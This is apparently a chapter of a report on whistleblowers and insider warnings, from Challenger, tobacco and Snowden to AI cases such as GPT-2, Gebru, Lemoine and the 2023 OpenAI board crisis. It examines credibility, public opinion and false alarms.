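On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and would cost lives. He asked for a team to work on the problem. Thiokol created one, but its members complained that they could not get the people and materials they needed.

On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers objected strongly. Boisjoly could not say how much the cold increased the risk, and gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger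 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. Boisjoly gave it his memos and described the teleconference. His colleague Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the launch approval, had already revealed that Thiokol had at first advised waiting.

Colleagues whose jobs depended on the shuttle contract shunned Boisjoly. One told him that if Boisjoly wrecked the company, he would find the colleague's children on his doorstep. Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer with post-traumatic stress and never returned to work at Thiokol. A court later dismissed his lawsuits against the company.

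Thiokol's managers could not deny that the teleconference had taken place, so they told the commission that the evidence had been inconclusive and that they had used their judgment. The company also cut Boisjoly off from NASA and took away most of McDonald's staff. After Rogers and members of Congress protested, it put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

The commission concluded that a failed seal had destroyed the shuttle and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the engineers had a stronger case than they had presented. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four earlier flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. NASA did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years.

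### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown and Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, headed research from 1989 to 1993 at Brown and Williamson, then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States. He later alleged that the company used ammonia compounds to boost the effect of nicotine, and that a company lawyer had altered the minutes of a scientific meeting about safer cigarettes. He also said that executives had kept coumarin, a flavouring that caused tumours in laboratory animals, in a pipe tobacco to protect sales. His most serious allegation was that the chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress in 1994 by testifying that he did not believe nicotine was addictive.

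The company dismissed Wigand in March 1993. It later sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement and suspended his severance benefits, which included medical cover for a daughter with a serious condition. He signed a stricter agreement to get the benefits back. Even so, he began secretly advising the Food and Drug Administration in 1994, and in August 1995 he recorded an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*.

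CBS's lawyers feared that Brown and Williamson would sue the network for inducing Wigand to break his contract, and in November CBS broadcast the story without his interview. Later that month he testified under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

By then Wigand, who had earned about $300,000 a year, was a schoolteacher earning about a tenth of that. He had received death threats, and his marriage was ending. Brown and Williamson was suing him for theft, fraud and breach of contract.

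The company's investigators had also compiled a 500-page dossier that portrayed Wigand as a habitual liar, and its representatives gave it to the *Journal*. The reporters Suein Hwang and Milo Geyelin checked its main claims and found that many of the serious allegations rested on scant or contradictory evidence. Some were false, including one that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. It was fair to examine Wigand's honesty, because parts of his account depended on his word, but the dossier did not rebut what he had said about nicotine. After the *Journal* published its findings, attention shifted to the company's methods.

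Much of the evidence that supported Wigand was public before he came forward. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown and Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages of the company's documents. In May 1994 newspapers began to report on them, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. One was a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel described its business as "selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Glantz and his colleagues published an analysis of the documents in a leading medical journal in July 1995, and the university put the originals online. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major tobacco companies had manipulated nicotine and deceived the public about addiction for decades.

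In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, accept limits on advertising and open many internal records. The other four states, including Mississippi, had already settled. Brown and Williamson had dropped its case against Wigand during negotiations in 1997.

### Whether documents and accidents did more than the witnesses

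Challenger is the best evidence that an accident can do more than a witness to get a warning believed. Boisjoly had the same knowledge and reputation a month after the teleconference as he had that night. His own managers overruled him before the accident, but a presidential commission accepted his account afterwards. His memo helped because he had written it six months before anyone died, so no one could attribute it to hindsight or to a grievance over Thiokol's later treatment of him.

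Newspapers reported on the leaked tobacco documents about eighteen months before Wigand testified, and Mississippi had sued the industry by the end of the month in which those reports appeared. The states would probably have had a strong case without him.

The GE engineers had no secret documents and no disaster to point to. Minor cited a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but it had killed no one. Three years after Californians rejected the engineers' advice, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to pause new licences and rewrite many of its rules. American reactor orders had already dried up before the accident, and Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, argues that high costs did more than danger to end them.

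Personal sacrifice explains little about who prevailed. Only the GE engineers gave up their jobs voluntarily, and they had the least visible effect. Their resignations convinced people of their sincerity, which was never really in dispute. Boisjoly was still on Thiokol's payroll when he testified, and Wigand testified more than two years after Brown and Williamson dismissed him.

The witnesses still added things missing from the paper record. Investigators could have traced the Challenger accident to a seal from photographs and wreckage, but McDonald and Boisjoly told them about the argument over whether to launch, which had taken place by telephone. Wigand could explain what the chemistry was for and face cross-examination. The documents also depended on insiders. Williams had access to the tobacco papers only because he worked for the company's lawyers, and Boisjoly wrote his own best evidence.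 An employee worried about a specific danger may do more good by writing a dated memo than by resigning eloquently.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

These engineers and scientists mostly spoke about existing faults or harms. Boisjoly had seen the soot, GE had measured the forces that worried Bridenbaugh, and researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer four decades before Wigand spoke out. Some AI insiders also disclose present facts, such as a safety test that a company skipped, and the comparison fits them well. But the most alarming claims from AI insiders are usually about systems that don't exist yet, so no inspector can examine them.

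Minor's letter is the closest match to the AI cases, because much of it was a forecast. Fifty years later, the world has not run out of uranium and American reactors do not run on plutonium. Bridenbaugh's narrow claim about the containment held up much better. This is one comparison within one case, but it suggests that an insider's expertise in a machine does not necessarily make them good at predicting the future of an industry.

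An accident might also do less to show whether a warning about AI was right. Engineers understood how a rocket joint could fail, so the loss of Challenger confirmed a particular warning. If an AI system caused serious but limited damage, one expert could interpret it as the first sign that humans were losing control, while another could interpret it as an ordinary software fault. No accident can confirm a warning of human extinction in time for people to act on it.

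The employers' public positions also differ. Tobacco executives denied that nicotine was addictive, so Wigand's testimony directly contradicted them. Several heads of AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe. An employee who gives the same warning may therefore be agreeing with her boss, and she resembles Wigand only if she contradicts what the company says about its own conduct.

These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Earlier shuttles had landed safely despite damaged O-rings. If Challenger had done the same, few people outside Thiokol would have heard of Boisjoly, although his reasoning would have been just as sound. Insiders rarely become the subject of books and films if the disaster they predict never happens, or if they are right about a danger that nobody investigates. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how often insiders' warnings prove correct.

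## Whether the public sees whistleblowers as heroes or traitors, 2013 to 2026

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents about phone and internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied the documents and given them to journalists. American prosecutors charged him with espionage and theft, and Russia granted him asylum. Over the next eight months pollsters repeatedly asked Americans what they thought of him, and the results depended heavily on the question.

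In *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013), Quinnipiac University reported that 55% of 2,014 registered voters considered Edward Snowden "more of a whistle-blower" and 34% "more of a traitor". Quinnipiac University (2013) got the same result when it polled again at the end of July, just before he accepted asylum. But in Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted*, a survey of 1,512 adults, only 49% thought the leak served the public interest, and 54% wanted the government to prosecute him. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people held both views.

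A later Pew survey found a clear majority against the leaks that autumn (Pew Research Center, 2013), but by January the public had split almost evenly again (Pew Research Center, 2014).

| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–16 June 2013 | Pew Research Center | Does the leak serve or harm the public interest? | 49% serves, 44% harms |
| 12–16 June 2013 | Pew Research Center | Should the government prosecute the leaker? | 54% yes |
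| 28 June–8 July 2013 | Quinnipiac University | Traitor or whistleblower? | 34% traitor, 55% whistleblower |
| 28–31 July 2013 | Quinnipiac University | Traitor or whistleblower? | 34% traitor, 55% whistleblower |
| 30 October–6 November 2013 | Pew Research Center | Did the leaks serve or harm the public interest? | 34% served, 55% harmed |
| January 2014 | Pew Research Center | Did the leaks serve or harm the public interest? | 45% served, 43% harmed |

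Quinnipiac's question probably helped Snowden, because voters who merely disapproved of him had no criticism milder than "traitor" to choose. The question also said that he had released information about a phone scanning programme, but not that the information was secret. Still, nobody randomly assigned the two wordings to similar people, so the polls cannot show how much of the gap came from wording and how much from timing or from polling voters rather than all adults.

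Party made little difference to opinions of Snowden. In Quinnipiac's July poll, Republicans called him a whistleblower by 55% to 38% and Democrats by 49% to 39%. In Pew's June survey, 59% of each party wanted him prosecuted, even though Democrats were more likely to approve of the surveillance. Republicans differed more among themselves. In the autumn, supporters of the Tea Party, a movement hostile to federal power, split 45% to 43% on whether the leaks had done harm, while other Republicans thought they had by 61% to 30%. Age also mattered, with voters under 30 preferring "whistleblower" by 68% to 23% and those over 65 by only 48% to 39%.

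Pew had asked a similar question in December 2010, after the website WikiLeaks released a huge collection of American diplomatic papers. Only 29% thought the release served the public interest. One likely reason for the difference is that the NSA documents concerned ordinary Americans, 54% of whom thought the government had probably collected data about their own calls and messages.

### Fairness against loyalty

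Someone who reports a colleague may be acting fairly and disloyally at the same time. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested whether people who put fairness above loyalty are more willing to report wrongdoing. In the first study, 83 people answered questions about the two values, such as whether they would rather have a fair friend or a loyal one. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Those who favoured fairness were more willing to report, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

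To test whether the values cause the reporting, Waytz and colleagues next tried to shift people's values. They randomly assigned 142 people to write about why being just matters more than being loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale, the fairness group's average willingness to report was 4.98, against 4.47 for the loyalty group. In a repeat with 151 people, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30.

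They also asked 135 people to recall a time when they had either reported someone they knew or kept quiet. Fairness was among the reasons given by 72% of those who had reported and only 5% of those who had not. People may find a flattering reason for a decision after they have made it. The last study avoided this problem by giving 157 online workers a chance to report someone. The workers wrote about either fairness or loyalty among workers on their site, then saw a sloppy piece of work supposedly done by the previous participant. Those who had written about fairness were more inclined to say that this person had broken the rules and that the researchers should block them, averaging 4.36 against 3.72 for those who had written about loyalty.

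Participants in all five studies were deciding whether to report someone, so the results do not directly show how an observer judges a person who has already done so. The essay experiments are still suggestive, because the choice of essay made a clear difference when the culprit was a friend or relative and almost none when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37 in the first experiment). Most of the public are strangers to an AI company's staff, so they have little loyalty to weigh against fairness, while the whistleblower's colleagues have a great deal.

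Colleagues may also be hostile because they are implicated. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note in a review that the people who disparage a dissenter often took part in the questionable conduct themselves. In a 2008 experiment by Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, some participants completed a task with racist implications and then learned that another person had refused. They disliked the refuser, whereas people who had only watched preferred him to someone who had gone along. An AI researcher who resigns on moral grounds puts former teammates in a similar position, since her departure implies that they should leave too.

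Loyalty can also count in a whistleblower's favour, depending on which group an observer has in mind. The columnist David Brooks, quoted by Waytz and colleagues, wrote that Snowden had "betrayed his employers". In a *New York Times* essay, Waytz, Dungan and Young pointed out that many others had described the same act as a "larger loyalty" to the greater good. van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowing involves a choice between loyalties to narrower and wider groups, and that drawing attention to the wider group may make people more willing to speak up.

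### What happens to them at work

Public sympathy does little to protect whistleblowers from their employers. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. In a 1999 study by the sociologists Rothschild and Miethe, about two-thirds of whistleblowers who had complained outside their organisation said co-workers had criticised or avoided them. Nearly as many said employers in their field had blacklisted them.

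Whistleblowers fare better in less dramatic cases. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2013 survey of American workers, 21% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Most such reports concern ordinary misconduct, while the fraud cases threatened whole companies. An AI insider who publicly accuses her employer of endangering humanity is more like the fraud whistleblowers.

By contrast, 81% of likely voters in a Marist poll said stronger laws to protect employees who report corporate fraud were a priority, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for such laws. The gap reflects who is responding as much as any difference between what people say and what they do. The voters approve of whistleblowers in general and face no consequences themselves, while managers and colleagues have to deal with a particular one.

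There are no comparable figures for retaliation at AI companies, and single cases are hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Fear of what colleagues will think may silence people well before anyone threatens their jobs. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they feared for their reputations.

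### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen was the first insider from a large technology company to combine a major leak with a carefully organised public campaign. She was a product manager working on misinformation at Facebook, and before leaving in May 2021 she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them in September. In one presentation, Facebook's researchers had written that the company's Instagram app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen identified herself on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, alleging that Facebook had misled investors.

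She had professional help throughout. Whistleblower Aid, a legal charity, represented her. A public relations firm founded by Bill Burton, a former aide to President Obama, handled the American media, and an organisation funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar supported her work in Europe. This help got her documents to journalists and legislators on two continents, but conservative commentators used Burton's involvement and her donations to Democrats against her, and accused her of wanting more censorship.

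Facebook mostly attacked Haugen's standing. After the hearing, a spokeswoman noted that Haugen had worked at the company for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This mattered little because other employees had written the research she disclosed, so Facebook had to dispute the research too. It argued that the newspaper had exaggerated small studies and ignored the many girls who said Instagram helped them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained of a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively.

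Senators of both parties praised her, and the Democrat Ed Markey called her a "21st-century American hero". She had expected to be called disloyal, and before she lost access to Facebook's network, she left a message there saying that she loved the company and wanted to save it. Her effect on public opinion is less clear. In a CNN poll that November, 76% of adults thought Facebook made society worse, but many had disliked it before they heard of her.

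### Polls on AI whistleblowers

Most polling on AI whistleblowers comes from one advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute. The group says it wants to shape public opinion as well as measure it, and to use its findings to press legislators to act on catastrophic risks. Its figures may still be accurate, but its choice of questions deserves attention.

The AI Policy Institute's earliest relevant poll, *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch*, was about a real departure. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety. Pollsters told 1,089 registered voters about his complaint, other recent departures and the closure of his team, then asked how this affected their view of OpenAI. Of the respondents, 47% said it made them view the company less favourably, 9% said more favourably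 and 44% said it made no difference. People are poor judges of what has changed their minds, and the poll had no comparison group that heard nothing about the departures. It also cannot separate the effect of Leike's words from the effect of the team's closure.

Two other polls asked about legal protection. In AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, a June 2024 survey of 1,481 voters, 69% wanted to ban AI companies from retaliating against an employee who leaks safety concerns to the public. Two years later the institute asked 1,007 likely voters about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress. Again 69% supported it, while 14% opposed it and 17% were unsure. The second poll's respondents came from online panels that people choose to join and were weighted to match the electorate, with a margin of error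 of 4.2 points, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

The full wording, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), is fairly balanced. The question described a bill that would protect employees who report safety risks or legal violations to the government and would override restrictive confidentiality agreements. It included supporters' argument that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, and opponents' warning of costly legal disputes and of employees leaking company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns". Support was 68% among Democrats, 70% among Republicans and 69% among independents.

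The order of the questions was less balanced, because respondents were asked about the bill after a long series of questions on AI policy, including whether there is a serious risk of losing control of AI. They also supported nearly every other proposal, including mandatory safety testing (71%) and cybersecurity rules for AI companies (70%), so the bill's 69% may largely reflect a general wish for tighter rules on AI. A person can want legal protection for whistleblowers and still doubt a particular whistleblower, much as some Americans approved of Snowden's leak and wanted him prosecuted.

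Surveys for news organisations and by independent research centres have focused on the technology and its leaders. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Later polling, such as the poll reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), again found broad support for safety rules. None of these surveys gave respondents a choice between "whistleblower" and "traitor", as Quinnipiac's poll of voters did in 2013.

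### Disloyal to an employer, a movement or a country

Without such a poll, we can only say tentatively how people judge the loyalty of AI insiders. The most obvious charge against them is disloyalty to their employer, which probably matters little to a public that distrusts the employers. Even the employer may not make this charge. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

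Mainly insiders care whether a person who resigns or blows the whistle has been disloyal to a movement. Many safety researchers took jobs at AI companies because they and their friends believed that careful people should have a say in the companies' decisions. Some of those friends may see a resignation as a waste of influence, and others may think it came years too late. Outsiders are more likely to accuse the person of being too loyal to a movement, as critics did with the General Electric engineers in 1976.

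The charge of betraying his country did Snowden the most harm, but so far it is hard to apply to most AI insiders, who have mainly disclosed opinions, contracts and company conduct rather than state secrets. This could change if an insider published technical details that helped a foreign rival. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, 71% of voters ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate. Many people might want a researcher prosecuted for publishing a model, even if they want to protect researchers who report skipped safety tests.

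## Early insider claims about AI and the charge of false alarm, 2019 to 2022

People who doubt AI insiders sometimes say that the industry has raised false alarms before. They cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse, and Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Between these episodes, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who had warned about harms that already existed.

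### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence with paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, produce abusive or fake social media posts, and send spam. OpenAI therefore published only a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

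OpenAI called this an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and it hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. The post does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which journalists and critics often attribute to OpenAI.

Many researchers were scornful. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, recalled five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024) that some people saw odd marketing for a trinket, others an offence against academic openness, and others clueless young people making claims about a world they did not understand. Other responses were milder. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model without claiming to know whether OpenAI was wrong.

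OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. In August it said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse or its research partners' findings gave it reason not to. It released the full model in November. By then a group of students had published a similar one, partly to show that they could.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described "minimal evidence of misuse" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the report that accompanied these releases. They had monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Some users had discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. They admitted they would probably not have seen what governments or skilled criminals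 were doing.

The worry had some basis. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But OpenAI had seen no instance of anyone misusing GPT-2 by the time it released the full model.

In 2024 Clark judged that every misuse on the list had since happened, but mostly with much better models and much later than he had expected. The effects had also been less serious so far than he had expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money, was not on OpenAI's list. Clark also thought the team had done too few experiments. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had done nothing similar to support its warning about impersonation. He suspected that holding the model back had encouraged other groups to build and publish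 their own.

Clark was criticising his own work, which makes him easier to believe. But he also used the episode to explain his doubts about requiring licences to develop AI, and those doubts suited Anthropic, which he had since co-founded.

GPT-2 is a poor example to use against people who resign, because the warning came from the company itself, which gained publicity and gave up little. Critics connect it to later insiders because several of its authors, including Clark and Dario Amodei, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. They said little in public against OpenAI.

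### Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru left Google far more publicly in December 2020. She led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and had written a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. The paper argued that these models used a great deal of energy and absorbed racist and sexist language from training data too large for anyone to check. It also warned that readers could mistake fluent text for understanding.

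Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google could not meet them. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation immediately. It objected to an email she had sent telling colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

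The two sides agreed on most of these facts but disagreed about what to call them. Gebru had offered to negotiate a departure, and Google ended her employment at once. Either way, she had knowingly put her job at risk, which is evidence that she meant what she said.

More than 2,600 Google employees and more than 4,000 people outside the company signed a petition in her support. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff but did not accept that Google had dismissed her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

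Gebru's job was to study systems that companies were already building and selling. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Claims like this are hard to dismiss as false alarms, because anyone with the photographs and the software can repeat the test. Dean argued that Gebru's paper on language models left out remedies for their energy use and learned prejudice, but he did not deny either problem. Other researchers could judge his criticism once the paper appeared in March 2021.

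### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine's job at Google was to test LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, for prejudice, for example against certain religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Talking with LaMDA convinced him that it was a person.

Lemoine's evidence was a set of conversations with the chatbot LaMDA. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he transcribed nine and submitted them to Google with a written argument. In one, the chatbot described itself as a person and discussed its rights. His internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, was more careful than the headlines that followed. In it he wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that people should take it seriously.

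The transcript was weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine (2022) explained in the published version that he and a colleague had combined several sessions and edited some of their own prompts, though never LaMDA's replies. At one point he told the chatbot he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA generated several possible replies and chose the one that scored best on qualities such as being sensible and interesting. A system built this way, and trained on text by people who have feelings, could easily answer yes whether or not it felt anything.

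Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently broken its employment and data security policies, according to Dawn's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). The company told reporters that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that his claims were "wholly unfounded".

Outside experts mostly agreed with Google. In Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the idea "nonsense on stilts". Mitchell explained that such systems model how people express intentions in text but have no intentions of their own. Her opinion deserves more weight than most because Google had dismissed her in 2021, two months after Gebru's exit, so she had no obvious reason to take its side.

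Lemoine appears to have been sincere. He lost a good job over his claim, and in a later interview with Futurism he still believed that some AI systems were sentient. He also had access to a model that the public could not use. But neither losing his job nor having that access made the transcript better evidence. Once he published it, outsiders could understand why he believed his claim, but they had reasons to remain unconvinced.

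### What counts as a false alarm

Lemoine claimed that an existing system was sentient. Scientists have no agreed test for sentience, so nobody can prove him wrong, but his evidence did not support the claim, and it is fair to count the episode against his judgment.

OpenAI took a precaution, which can be sensible even if nothing bad happens. Suppose a careful company delays a model whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious harm. Nine times out of ten, the model will prove harmless and critics will be able to mock the delay. Now suppose an observer thinks the company is equally likely to be careful in this way or to be an alarmist that delays models with only a 1% chance of harm. If the next delayed model proves harmless, he should lower his estimate that the company is careful only from 50% to about 48%, because a harmless result was likely either way. He would need many such cases to tell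 the two apart.

OpenAI gave no probability for GPT-2, though, so nobody can say how far its expectations were wrong. Clark's regret about the missing experiments matters because measurements would have let critics dispute the size of the risk instead of the company's motives.

Public authorities face the same difficulty when they take precautions. In June 2026 the city of Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people to leave coastal homes before a storm swell that did limited damage, and commentators asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings*, point out that a sound precaution can look just like an overreaction when the harm is smaller than forecast. They recommend that officials publish their reasons and openly review the decision afterwards. The most useful thing about the GPT-2 episode may be that OpenAI did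 much of this.

Warnings that future AI could escape human control cannot yet be judged right or wrong, because they concern a time that has not arrived. The world's survival so far does not refute them. A forecast with no date can never be proved wrong, so a speaker who makes only such forecasts gives listeners no record to judge.

### Research on false alarms

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. This has let researchers test for the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after false alarms.

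The strongest evidence for it is Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different proportions of false alarms, allowing for other differences. The paper estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the proportion was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely areas typically vary). These are large effects, but the data did not show who had heard a warning or taken shelter.

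Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. Residents of counties with a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher had about 18% lower odds of having taken protective action. But nearly two-thirds of residents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, though in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Residents' impressions of the frequency also did not predict whether they acted. It is hard to see how people could lose faith because of false alarms they had not noticed, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their own result.

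A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with a total of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. The actual false-alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

Experiments can distinguish cause from coincidence better than surveys can. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that was sometimes wrong. When false alarms rose from 64% to 68% of the program's recommendations to salt, participants followed its advice less often, an effect that PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes as moderate. Slightly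 reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

A single false alarm may do little damage to trust in later warnings. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some outside the alert area. Most were still willing to follow future warnings, although they were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts.

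These results on weather and earthquake warnings are hard to apply to AI warnings. A weather agency issues hundreds of warnings, people learn within hours whether each was right, and taking shelter takes little effort. AI insiders work for different companies, warn of different dangers and often ask for new laws. Most importantly, none of these studies tested whether one person's false alarm makes people distrust someone else. Lemoine's mistake can make people distrust a safety researcher at OpenAI only if they treat AI insiders as a single source.

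### Whether later insiders lost credibility

Some critics treat these early claims as false alarms. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About two months later it made the model widely available with added safeguards. Marcus argued in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Amodei, Clark and others had been repeating a routine of "Scare, hype, release" since GPT-2.

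Marcus still uses GPT-2 in his criticism, but he offers no evidence that it has made audiences trust insiders less. The later release of Mythos does not prove that the first warning was insincere, because Anthropic had said from the start that it meant to develop safeguards and then release models of this kind more broadly.

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same comparison. OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of serious flaws that Mythos had found, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Decoder quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but that he expected the caution was justified this time.

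One developer is not representative of the public, and people who follow AI closely are the most likely to remember GPT-2 at all. Researchers could test whether these episodes damaged later insiders' credibility by reminding half the participants in an experiment of GPT-2 or Lemoine before showing everyone the same new warning. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the damage is still only an assertion. Even the tornado studies, which had thousands of respondents and a clear record of which warnings were false, reached conflicting results on whether false alarms have an effect.

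## Anonymous leaks and rival employee accounts in the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

In November 2023, four OpenAI directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff demanded his return. Unnamed sources then told reporters that researchers had warned the board about a dangerous discovery. Hardly anyone else could see the evidence these insiders disagreed about, whereas outsiders could judge Blake Lemoine's claim because he had published his evidence.

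OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the organization's mission rather than to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits humanity. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) published on Friday 17 November, the four directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no example. The directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent members who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

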